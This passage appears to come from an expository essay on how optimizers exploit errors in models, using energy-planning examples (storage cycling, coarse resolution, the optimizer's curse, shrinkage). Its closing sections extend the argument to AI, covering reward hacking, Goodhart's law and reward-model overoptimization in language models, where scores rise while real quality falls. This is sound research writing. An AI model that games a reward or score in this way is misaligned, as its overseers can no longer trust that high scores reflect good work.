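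Limits matter in the same way. MESSAGE could cap the emissions of each pollutant, but the IIASA team did not use the caps. Keepin suspected that the caps would have left some regions with no feasible design. In the Middle East and North Africa, cheap gas could have supplied nearly all the electricity, but the input data required the model to build some light-water reactors. The documentation mistakenly labelled these minimums as maximums.

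### Coarse steps in price, space and time

The IIASA model's two uranium prices are an example of coarse resolution. Each extra $44 per kilogram of uranium added $10 to the cost of a kilowatt-year from a light-water reactor, so breeders, at $143 per kilowatt-year, became cheaper once uranium cost more than about $97 per kilogram. If the price had risen gradually as miners used up the better deposits, the model would have switched to breeders when uranium reached that price. With only two prices, it switches when the cheaper class of uranium runs out, whether the next price is $98 or $110.

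Large regions cause a similar problem. The region containing Western Europe and Japan also included coal-rich Australia and South Africa. Häfele and Rogner explain that, without extra limits, the model would have treated Australian and South African coal as a domestic resource of Western Europe, available to European power stations as if it were mined nearby. The modellers had to collect separate production ceilings from coal experts and add them up by hand.

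Coarse time steps can also change which technology is cheapest in a model. Suppose a village needs a steady 100 kilowatts (kW), and solar panels produce a fifth of their capacity on average. If the model has one step per day, the solar design needs 500 kW of panels. At €40 per kW a year, they cost €20,000 a year, less than a geothermal plant at €25,000. If the model splits the day into twelve hours of sun and twelve of darkness, the solar design also needs a battery for 1,200 kilowatt-hours. At €10 per kilowatt-hour a year, the battery raises the cost of the solar design to €32,000 even before losses, which is more than the geothermal plant costs.

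The problem is visible in topology optimization, which engineers use to decide where to put material in a part. A program divides a flat sheet into small squares and fills some with metal to find the stiffest part of a given weight. With the simplest type of square, the result often contains checkerboard patches of filled and empty squares. These patches are stiff in the model, but real squares that touch only at their corners would have almost no stiffness.

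The program overestimates the checkerboard's stiffness because it models the sheet with the simplest kind of square, which can deform only through the movement of its four corners. When the whole sheet stretches evenly, two filled squares meet at each inner corner and pull on it with equal and opposite forces. The model's checkerboard therefore stretches as evenly as solid metal and has exactly half of its stiffness for half the weight. A real sheet with holes that is equally stiff in every direction can reach at most a quarter of the solid's stiffness at that weight. The model thus rates the checkerboard as twice as stiff as the best such sheet, so a margin much larger than a near-tie can still come from model error.

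Smaller squares only produce a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness. Squares with extra points along their edges mostly remove the pattern because they can bend in more ways. Another common remedy is a filter that averages each square with its neighbours.

### Storage that charges and discharges at once

When wind and solar plants produce more than consumers need, operators can curtail them, or turn their output down. Many models can also dispose of the surplus by charging and discharging a store at the same time, which loses some of the electricity because the store returns only part of the energy it takes in. Kittel and Schill (2022) named this behaviour in *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling* and showed how a renewable energy target can reward it.

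Suppose a model must supply a share $\varphi$ of demand from renewable sources. The modeller might write

$$\sum_t G_t \ge \varphi \sum_t d_t,$$

where $G_t$ is renewable generation and $d_t$ is demand in hour $t$. In one sunny hour, demand is 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the panels could produce more. Normally they would deliver 100 MWh and the operator would curtail the rest. But suppose a store that loses 20% of its energy takes in 10 MWh and gives back 8 MWh in the same hour. The panels can then generate 102 MWh, of which 92 MWh go straight to consumers. Consumers still receive 100 MWh in total, but renewable generation has risen by 2 MWh, all of it wasted, and the waste counts towards the target. The model saves money because it can meet the target with fewer wind turbines.

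Many real targets share the storage losses between renewable and conventional power, which adds $\varphi$ times the losses to the right-hand side. With a target of 80%, the 2 MWh of waste then brings the model only 0.4 MWh closer to the target. Cycling still pays, and the model needs more of it for the same effect. In Kittel and Schill's tests this version had the most cycling. The reward disappears only if renewable generation has to cover all the losses:

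$$\sum_t G_t \ge \varphi \sum_t d_t + \text{storage losses}.$$

Kittel and Schill compared these versions in a simplified power system with a target of 80%. Carbon emissions were 25% higher when the target excluded losses than when renewables had to cover all of them, and 6% higher when the losses were shared. The modeled system had less wind power and burned more coal. Part of the increase arises simply because a target that excludes losses requires less renewable energy. Requiring renewables to cover all the losses makes the target slightly too strict, with an actual renewable share of 81.2% instead of 80%, which Kittel and Schill consider a reasonable trade-off.

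Forbidding a store to charge and discharge in the same hour would not fully solve the problem, because the model could charge it in one hour and discharge it in the next. More efficient stores do not solve it either. They waste less in each cycle, but the model builds more of them, and cycling increases until the losses reach zero.

Cycling also occurs in models without a renewable target. If a solar plant and a store cost nothing to run, wasting surplus power through cycling costs the same as curtailing it, and the solver can return either. In *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs*, Parzen, Kittel and colleagues (2022) studied this in 124 simulations of a German power system supplied only by wind, solar power and hydrogen storage. They added an operating cost to one component at a time, from zero to €1,000 per MWh, and repeated the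 runs at three levels of solver accuracy.

With almost no operating cost, storage cycled in roughly 5,200 of the year's 8,760 hours. The cost that removed the cycling depended on the solver's accuracy:

| Solver accuracy | Operating cost that removed cycling |
|---|---|
| Low | €100 per MWh |
| Medium (the model's default) | €10 per MWh |
| High | €1 per MWh |

The true thresholds may be lower, because Parzen and colleagues tried only powers of ten. At the default accuracy, €1 per MWh already removed nearly all of the wasted energy, and they recommend that value as a minimum for that model and solver. This is a hundred times the average "noisy cost" that PyPSA-Eur adds to generators by default. A cost of €1 may be more realistic than zero, since turbines and stores wear out with use. One source they reviewed gives the operating cost of onshore wind as €1.40 per MWh.

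Here the cycling distorted operation much more than investment. It raised the apparent use of storage by up to 23% but hardly changed the capacities or the total cost. A planner could ignore it when deciding how much storage to build, but not when judging how hard the equipment would have to work. With a binding renewable target, the investment and operation results are both unreliable.

### Telling an artifact from a real difference

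A modeller can test a suspicious result by changing the model in several ways and checking whether the optimal design stays the same. The same test can be applied to one feature of the design, such as the breeders in the IIASA scenarios.

The simplest change is to vary the inputs within their actual uncertainty. The costs must vary separately, since doubling all of them, as the IIASA team did, does not change their order. If the estimates are $143 for breeders and $146 for light-water reactors, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10%, breeders are cheaper in only 56% of cases. The errors are probably correlated, because reactors share many of their costs, including concrete, labour and safety rules. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to 68%, which is still weak support for building one type as fast as possible.

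Next, the modeller can refine the resolution, for example by using ten uranium prices instead of two, or hourly steps instead of daily ones. If the breeders then arrive twenty years later, their original date came from the price classes. A feature that shrinks as the grid gets finer, as the checkerboard does, is also an artifact.

Changing the solver, its accuracy or its random seed reveals ties that the software has broken arbitrarily. This test exposes storage cycling in a model where wasting energy is free. It would not have exposed the problem with the breeders, because any exact solver would have found their $3 cost advantage, even though it was small.

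Some artifacts remain after all of these changes. Cycling that helps to meet a target lowers the modelled cost under any solver, and Kittel and Schill found that it stops only when operating costs are far above realistic levels. To catch it, the modeller has to check the design's hourly operation for a store that charges and discharges at once. Comparing the two cheapest designs item by item also helps. If one item, such as a coal plant without a scrubber or wasted energy that counts towards a target, accounts for the whole cost difference, the modeller knows what to check.

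A winner that fails the test may still be the best design, since failure means only that the model cannot show that it is. Some small differences are also real. In Eldridge and colleagues' electricity market, the cheapest schedule costs $5,405 less than the solver's first one, and this saving is probably real even though it is a hundred times smaller, in relative terms, than the breeders' lead. The costs are the generators' own offers rather than forecasts for 2050, both schedules serve the same demand, and most of the remaining errors affect both schedules alike.

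## What picking the cheapest estimate does to expected real cost

Suppose a modeller has removed every artifact, and each design's modelled cost may still be too high or too low but is right on average. The design with the lowest modelled cost will still tend to cost more than the model predicts. A low modelled cost can come from a low real cost or from an underestimate, and the lowest one usually comes from some of both.

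### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest case, three options have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with equal standard deviations. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Similarly, if three designs all really cost €100 billion and the errors have a standard deviation of €5 billion, the lowest modelled cost will average about €95.8 billion.

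The expected gap between the chosen design's estimated and real cost grows with the number of options, and is 1.54 units for ten equal options. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated 3.85 units for 10,000 options and 4.86 for a million, so this hundredfold increase adds only about one unit.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) has a short proof that works for errors of any shape. Let $R$ stand for real cost and $M$ for modelled cost, let $k$ be the design with the lowest modelled cost, and let $m$ be the design that is really cheapest. Then

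$$R_k - M_k \;\ge\; R_m - M_k \;\ge\; R_m - M_m.$$

The first step holds because the real cost of $k$ cannot be lower than that of $m$, and the second because $k$ has the lowest modelled cost. The right-hand side is the error of one particular design, which averages zero. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more, and its average is zero only if the planner is certain to pick $m$.

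A linear program has infinitely many designs to choose from, but picking the cheapest still tends to understate the real cost. Suppose technologies A and B both really cost €50 per kilowatt a year, and the model's price for each is equally likely to be €40 or €60. If the two errors are independent, at least one price is €40 three times out of four. The cheapest design then costs €45 on average in the model, but €50 in reality. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages.

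If both prices are always wrong in the same direction, for instance because the modeller assumed the wrong interest rate, the modelled cost averages €50 and the disappointment disappears. Smith and Winkler use a similar two-option example to show that shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse.

Real differences between the options weaken it too. Smith and Winkler gave three options true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with errors of one unit. The disappointment figures in their 2006 paper were too low because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

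| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) still reproduces the old figures, such as 0.22 for a separation of 1.

At a separation of 0.2, the planner misses the best option 58% of the time, but it loses less on average than the 0.2 units a purely random pick would lose. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) makes the same point about selection in general, that it is much less difficult if mistakes are measured only by the value they lose. In a near-tie, then, the planner often picks the wrong design and is badly wrong about its cost, but the choice itself adds little to the real cost.

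### Real savings and disappointment in a normal model

To compare an exact optimizer with a random draw, we need designs that differ in both real cost and error. Let $v$ be a design's real saving compared with the average design, as a percentage of the average cost, and let $e$ be its model error. The modelled saving is then $s = v + e$. Assume that $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$, and that the designs are independent of each other. The reliability of the modelled savings is the share of their variance that is real:

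$$r = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

For a design with modelled saving $s$, the expected real saving is $rs$ and the expected disappointment is $(1-r)s$. A selection rule therefore affects both only through the average modelled saving of the designs it picks.

Modelled savings have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s = \sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. The best of $N$ designs has an average modelled saving of $m_N \sigma_s$, where $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. A random draw from the top fraction $q$ has an average of $i_q \sigma_s$, where $i_q$ is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off divided by $q$. Multiplying by $r$ and $1-r$ gives

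| Rule | Expected real saving | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest modelled cost of $N$ designs | $m_N\,\sigma_v^2/\sigma_s$ | $m_N\,\sigma_e^2/\sigma_s$ |
| Random draw from the top fraction $q$ | $i_q\,\sigma_v^2/\sigma_s$ | $i_q\,\sigma_e^2/\sigma_s$ |

Arbuzov (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the disappointment of the best of $N$ in *Decision System Engineering*, and applies it to AI systems that generate several answers and return the highest-scoring one.

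Take 10,000 designs and a draw from the best 1%. DasGupta and colleagues' figure for $m_N$ is 3.85. Plant and animal breeders, who also select from the top of a distribution, have tables of $i_q$, and the one in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* puts it at 2.665 for the top 1%. The results depend heavily on which of the two standard deviations is larger:

| $\sigma_v$ | $\sigma_e$ | Real saving: cheapest / draw | Real cost given up by the draw | Disappointment: cheapest / draw |
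|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.19% / 0.13% | 0.06% | 19.2% / 13.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 13.6% / 9.4% | 4.2% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.2% / 13.3% | 5.9% | 0.19% / 0.13% |

Suppose the average design costs €100 billion a year. In the first row, the designs differ little in real cost, so the random draw raises expected real cost by only about €60 million while cutting expected disappointment by €5.9 billion. Even ignoring the model and drawing from all 10,000 designs would raise expected real cost by only €190 million. In the last row, the designs differ clearly in real cost, and the same draw raises expected real cost by €5.9 billion while cutting expected disappointment by €60 million.

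The planner cannot tell these two cases apart from the modelled costs. In both, the modelled savings have a standard deviation of 5.02%, and the best design looks about 19.3% cheaper than the average one. Almost none of that saving is real in the first case, but almost all of it is in the second. To tell which case applies, the planner needs evidence from outside the model about the size of its errors.

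When errors are as large as the real differences, as in the middle row, the ranking is also a poor guide to which designs are among the best. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, studied how well rules can select the top tenth under these conditions. Even if a rule used the exact distributions of quality and error, an option it selected had little better than an even chance of belonging in the top tenth.

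### Shared errors and omitted costs

Only the part of the error that differs between designs belongs in $\sigma_e$, because treating shared errors as independent makes random selection look better than it is. If the total error is 5% but the errors of any two designs have a correlation of 0.9, the part specific to each design is only 1.6%. With $\sigma_v$ still at 0.5%, the random draw then raises expected real cost by 0.18%, three times as much as before, and reduces the disappointment from 5.8% to 4.0%.

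The normal model also assumes that the error is noise in the modelled cost, such as a wrong price for turbines. An omitted cost can behave differently. Suppose the model gets every cost it includes right but leaves out environmental damage, which varies between designs and is unrelated to their modelled cost. Each design's expected real cost is then its modelled cost plus the average damage, so the expected overrun is the same for the cheapest design as for any other. A random draw gives up the full difference in modelled cost without reducing that overrun.

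The average saving from choosing the design with a slightly lower modelled cost depends heavily on which of the two kinds of error the model has. Suppose two designs have modelled costs of €100.0 billion and €100.3 billion. If the error is noise with a reliability of 1%, as in the first row of the table, choosing the design with the lower estimate saves about €3 million on average. If the error is an omitted cost unrelated to the modelled one, that choice saves the full €0.3 billion on average, even if the omitted cost varies by €5 billion from one design to the next. If designs look cheap because they do more of the damage that the model ignores, choosing the lower estimate can raise the expected real cost.

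### Why the draw reduces surprise and not cost

In the normal model, the expected real saving $rs$ rises with the modelled saving $s$ whenever the reliability $r$ is above zero. So even at a reliability of 1%, the design with the lowest modelled cost also has the lowest expected real cost. Choosing at random among the good designs sometimes selects one with a higher expected real cost.

The result does not depend on real costs being normally distributed. In *On a Problem in the Theory of k Populations*, Bahadur (1950) considered how to select one or more populations with as high an average as possible, given equal-sized samples from several normal populations with unknown means and the same variance. Bahadur proved that, whatever the true means are, always selecting only the population with the largest sample mean is the best rule among those that ignore the populations' names (impartial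 rules).

Gu and Koenker point out that a result of Bahadur's favors picking the top estimate over first testing whether the options differ significantly and dividing the choice among several if they do not. Many people would find the testing procedure more natural, but it is inadmissible, meaning that picking the top estimate does at least as well for every possible set of true values and better for some. Drawing one of the tied options at random has the same expected result as dividing the choice among them. So when designs are alike beforehand and have independent errors of equal size, a near-tie is no reason to randomize if the aim is the lowest expected cost.

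The random draw reduces disappointment only because it picks designs with less impressive estimates. A planner can do better by keeping the cheapest design and correcting the forecast. In the flat case above, with an average cost of €100 billion, the cheapest design has a modelled cost of €80.7 billion and an expected real cost of €99.8 billion. A planner who budgets €99.8 billion should expect no disappointment and still has the better design. As Gelman (2026) puts it in *The optimizer's curse*, the curse is that the naive estimate of the value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad.

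*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, in randomized experiments, estimating the winner's value and choosing the right winner call for different corrections.

A second estimate with independent errors also removes the bias from the forecast. The planner chooses the design with the first estimate and budgets with the second, which is right on average because it was not used to make the choice. The drawback, according to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, is that information held back for the forecast cannot be used to choose the design.

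Bahadur's result also requires the errors to be normal or nearly normal. Gu and Koenker cite Portnoy's 1982 warning that departures from normality can easily upset such rankings. If most errors are small but a few are enormous, and one design looks 30% cheaper than all the others, the gap is more likely to come from an error than from a real saving.

### When some designs have larger errors

The argument changes when the model's estimates are more precise for some designs than for others. Gupta and Miescke (1986), in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity*, compared picking the largest estimate with picking at random, which finds the best of $k$ options with probability $1/k$ whatever the true values are. Picking the largest estimate can guarantee a probability of at least $1/k$ only if all the estimates are equally precise. If the best option has a precise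 estimate and the options close to it in true value have noisy ones, the rule performs "worse than at random".

Arbuzov gives an extreme example from auctions. Ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one of them knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. In the same way, if ten designs have almost the same real cost and the model's estimate is exact only for the best one, an exact optimizer will pick that design about once in 500 times. A random draw would pick it once in ten times.

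Gupta and Miescke count only how often a rule finds the best option, and missing it costs little when the designs are this close. The loss becomes serious when a noisy estimate hides a real difference. Suppose comparable designs really cost €100 billion on average, with a standard deviation of €3 billion. Design A uses proven technology and design B relies on a new kind of storage:

| | Design A | Design B |
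|---|---|---|
| Modelled cost | €97 billion | €94 billion |
| Standard deviation of the error | €1 billion | €6 billion |
| Reliability | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected real cost | €97.3 billion | €98.8 billion |

The last row comes from Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls the noisy ones further:

$$\text{expected real cost}_i = \bar{C} + r_i\,(M_i - \bar{C}),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average real cost of comparable designs and $r_i$ is the reliability of design $i$'s estimate. Design A keeps 90% of its apparent saving of €3 billion. Design B keeps only 20% of its €6 billion, so a modelled lead of €3 billion for B becomes an expected lead of €1.5 billion for A. To win, B would need a modelled cost below €86.5 billion.

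An exact optimizer that uses the modelled costs without adjustment picks B, which has an expected real cost of €98.8 billion. Choosing between A and B with equal probability lowers the expected real cost to €98.05 billion. Picking A after shrinkage lowers it further, to €97.3 billion, without any randomness.

This holds generally if the assumptions about averages and errors are correct. For any set of modelled costs, shrinkage identifies the design with the lowest expected real cost. A random draw can't do better, because its expected cost is an average over designs. The expected disappointment is zero because the forecast already allows for the error. If all the errors are equally large and the designs are alike beforehand, shrinkage corrects the forecasts but doesn't change the ranking, in line with Bahadur's result.

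### Where the shrinkage factors come from

Smith and Winkler recommend this adjustment and call it "disciplined skepticism". Ben-Haim raises a practical objection by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions of the true values and the errors. The choice between designs A and B depends on these distributions. If the real costs of comparable designs had a standard deviation of more than about €5.8 billion instead of €3 billion, B would be the better choice after all. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that people who are unsure of the true spread tend to assume one that is too wide. They then shrink their estimates too little, and some of the disappointment remains.

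When there are many similar estimates with known error variances, statisticians can work out how far to shrink them mostly from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. The variance of the true values is roughly the variance of the estimates minus the variance of their errors. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) developed a version for Meta, which tests product changes in randomized experiments and launches those that seem to work. Their method adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment, and it removed more of the bias than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own data.

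*SAGE* (2026) applies the same idea to an AI system that searches for better prompts for a language model. Over several rounds, the winning prompts seemed to improve performance by 29.4%. *SAGE* treats this figure as too optimistic and shrinks the gain from each round. The reduction is large because the measurement noise was greater than the real differences between the prompts.

Experimenters and investors can both measure the error in their estimates more easily than energy planners can. Anyone can calculate the standard error of an experiment with thousands of users, but a model of Europe's power system in 2050 has no such standard error, and nobody can build the system a hundred times to measure one. Investors are somewhere in between, since they can check portfolios against later returns. A planner's best substitute is probably the record of past forecasts for each technology, which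 would at least show whether cost estimates for a new kind of storage deserve much less trust than those for an onshore turbine.

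## When a planner's search finds errors that do harm

Random noise means the design that looks cheapest will likely cost more than the model predicts, but if the noise is equally large for every design, that design still has the lowest expected cost. Errors can also depend on the design. If a model leaves out the cost of cleaning coal smoke, it most underestimates the cost of the designs that burn the most coal. A more thorough search of such a model finds designs with larger errors, and these can be worse in reality than designs the planner passed over earlier. AI researchers call this exploiting the model, or reward hacking when the score is a reward used to train an AI system.

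An error shared by every design leaves their order unchanged, so what matters, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, is how the error relates to the designs that the search favours. In the notation used earlier, where $s$ is a design's modelled saving, $v$ its real saving and $e$ its model error,

$$E[v \mid s] = s - E[e \mid s].$$

If the model's errors are independent normal noise, the expected error grows by less than one euro for each extra euro of modelled saving. Search starts to do harm when each extra euro saved in the model adds more than one euro of hidden cost.

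This happens more easily in a flat landscape. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that when real value and error are normally distributed and correlated, a higher score still means a higher real value on average, provided that the real values vary more than the errors. In a flat landscape the errors vary more, and the same formula can give the opposite result. Suppose real savings have a standard deviation of 0.5% and errors one of 5%, as in the flat case of the previous section. If the correlation between them is below −0.1, meaning that the model tends to overstate the savings of designs that are really expensive, the designs that look cheapest cost more than average. At a correlation of −0.3, the design that looks cheapest of 10,000 appears 18.8% cheaper than average but really costs about 0.4% more.

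### Regressional and extremal errors

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four types, two of which matter most here.

The regressional type is the optimizer's curse under another name, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable.

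In the extremal type, the search reaches designs unlike any the model was based on, where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. A cost formula that fits every grid with up to 30% solar power may be badly wrong at 90%. The formula may leave out terms that were too small to notice in the existing grids, or the system itself may behave differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

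Their other two types are causal and adversarial. In the causal type, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal, as when a planner puts so many turbines in one area that they slow the wind the plan relied on. In the adversarial type, someone else manipulates the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal errors to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A modeller can estimate regressional error from ordinary designs and correct for it with shrinkage. Extremal error may not appear until the search is strong enough to reach designs outside the familiar range, so a model's accuracy on ordinary designs is weak evidence that it is accurate about the design the search selects.

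### Heavy-tailed errors

Even errors unrelated to a design's real cost can make strong selection useless if a few of them are enormous. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a design looks 30% cheaper than average, and real savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%. If the model's errors have the same distribution, the best guess is that half of the apparent saving is real. But if the model is exact for most designs and makes an error of about 30% for one in a thousand, the apparent saving is almost certainly false. A real saving of 30% would be six standard deviations from the average, which happens about once in a billion designs.

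Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They score each option by its true value plus an independent error, and study how the average true value of the options above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, this average falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and the true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising. They note that the threshold could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. With such heavy-tailed errors, as the agent raises its threshold, its pick eventually does no better on average than a random pick from all the options.

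The outcome can be worse than that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively related among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go together with low true values. As the threshold $m$ rises, the average true value falls towards its minimum in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a thinner error tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter if $b = 3$ and to an eighth if $b = 4$, so in this example a thinner tail makes things worse. The damage therefore depends on which designs have the large errors as well as on the thickness of the tail.

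### Omitted attributes in a flat landscape

The best-known theory of incomplete objectives is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so the state would not be final.

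The argument holds however small the gain in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality raises both to 7.07. If levels cannot go below zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total is 14.1.

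This example also shows that when an objective is nearly flat near its optimum, a small gain in score can come with a much larger loss in what the objective omits. If the system kept diversity and well-being at 1 each, revenue and engagement quality would be 7 each. The system's own score would be only 1% lower, but the total across all four attributes would be 16, or 13% higher. Lowering diversity and well-being from 1 to 0 adds 0.14 points to the system's score and removes 2 points of value from those two attributes.

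A second theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. One condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In infrastructure planning the damage usually has a limit, since a plan can use only so much water or land. The first theorem also assumes that improving an attribute always takes resources away from the others. If the cheapest design is also the cleanest, leaving pollution out of the objective does no harm.

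Mild optimization can still help. In the content example, the total rises before it falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that a sufficiently constrained optimizer of an incomplete objective can improve on the present state, but a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information.

### An error that rises with the score

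In a hypothetical example, a power system costs about €100 billion a year, and the model leaves out an attribute such as how much water the plants draw from stressed rivers. Compared with a design that has none of the attribute, a design with the maximum costs 0.01% (€10 million) less in the model but 3% (€3 billion) more in reality. The designs are otherwise identical and spread evenly between these two extremes.

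An exact optimizer chooses the design with all of the attribute, which adds €3 billion to the real cost. A uniform draw from all the designs gives half of the attribute on average. A draw from the cheapest 10% gives about 95% on average, because those designs have between 90% and 100% of the attribute. This reduces the extra real cost only to €2.85 billion, and a more selective draw would reduce it even less.

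Solver tolerances offer little protection. With PyPSA-Eur's default tolerance of $10^{-5}$, the solver can miss at most €1 million of the €10 million saving, so it still takes at least 90% of the attribute.

The 95% figure assumes that nothing else separates the designs. Suppose other features, unrelated to the attribute, spread the modelled costs evenly over a range of 1%. The attribute then hardly affects the ranking, so a random draw from the cheapest 10% takes only about 51% of it. On average, the draw gives up about €50 million of modelled savings and avoids nearly €1.5 billion of hidden cost. An exact optimizer that can adjust the attribute separately still takes all of it. A random draw therefore fails against an omitted attribute that accounts for most of the difference in score among the designs, but works much better when the attribute accounts for little of it.

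Someone who knows about the attribute can fix the problem without randomness by adding a penalty for it. A penalty of just over a three-hundredth of the true harm would make the optimizer avoid the attribute completely.

### One false bargain among 10,000 designs

Suppose that 10,000 designs all have modelled costs near €100 billion. For 9,999 of them, this is also the real cost. An error, perhaps a missing line in the input file, makes the last one the cheapest in the model, but it would really cost 30% more than the others.

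The optimizer picks this design every time. A draw from the cheapest 10% picks it once in a thousand times. *Embedded Agency* uses the image of a large heap of apples with one rotten one, from which a random pick is very likely safe. The table compares this rare error with the steady one above, in its simple version:

| Rule | Steady error: extra real cost | Rare error: chance of the bad design | Rare error: expected extra cost |
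|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimizer | €3.00 billion | Certain | €30 billion |
| Draw from the cheapest 1% | €2.99 billion | 1 in 100 | €300 million |
| Draw from the cheapest 10% | €2.85 billion | 1 in 1,000 | €30 million |
| Draw from all designs | €1.50 billion | 1 in 10,000 | €3 million |

Random selection therefore protects well against rare errors but poorly against errors that rise steadily with the score. An error counts as rare if it affects a small share of designs compared with the share from which the planner draws. If one design in twenty had a false discount, those designs would fill half of the cheapest tenth.

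Whether this protection is worth its cost depends on how much the designs really differ. In the flat case of the previous section, drawing at random from the best 1% of designs raised the expected real cost by about €60 million. Suppose a design that looks cheap only because of a model error would really cost €30 billion more than the average design. The draw then lowers the expected cost if the chance that such a design exists is above about 0.2%. When real differences and errors were equally large, the draw raised the expected cost by €4.2 billion, and the chance would have to be above about 10%.

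A stronger search makes rare model errors more dangerous. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, show that if a model badly overrates a fraction $p$ of the candidates, the chance that the winner among $N$ candidates is one of them can reach roughly $Np$, up to certainty. If the model badly overrates one possible design in 10,000, an optimizer that looks at 100 random designs picks an overrated one about 1% of the time. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 random designs and practically 100% with a million.

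### Searches of learned models

Chemists and engineers often cannot test every candidate, so in offline model-based optimization they train a model on past test results and search it for the best design. The past tests rarely include designs as good as the one they want, so the search has to leave the range of the data. Two papers describe the extremal type in this setting. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how errors build up as a search moves step by step away from the data. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs as the main source of error.

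High average accuracy does not prevent this. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have an $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, as close to 1 as one likes and still rank the worst candidate first. For example, suppose the real costs of 10,000 designs have a standard deviation of 5%, and the model is exact except that it underestimates the cost of one average design by 30%. Its $R^2$ is 0.996. The best design is actually about 19% cheaper than average, but the misjudged one appears 30% cheaper, so the optimizer chooses it and misses the 19% saving.

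They also tested how well a model's accuracy predicts the quality of its choice, using three design tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. The candidates included 1,728 machine-learning configurations that they trained in full and a public set of 15,625 neural-network architectures. Across 432 fitted models, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and the real value lost by trusting the model's choice was as weak as 0.33 in one case, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.54. These tasks have fixed lists of candidates, so the search could not produce strange new designs as it can in an open-ended problem.

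### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Researchers have measured over-optimization most directly in language models, because they can track both the score and a better measure of quality during the same training run. The score often comes from a reward model, which learns from human judgments to grade answers. The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that study found that the gap between the score and the true reward grew with the strength of optimization and followed predictable curves.

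The same pattern appears in newer experiments with other kinds of scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score came from rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer, and a separate benchmark measured how well the training carried over to other questions. On medical questions, both measures rose at first. The benchmark result peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the benchmark result fell 22 points from its peak.

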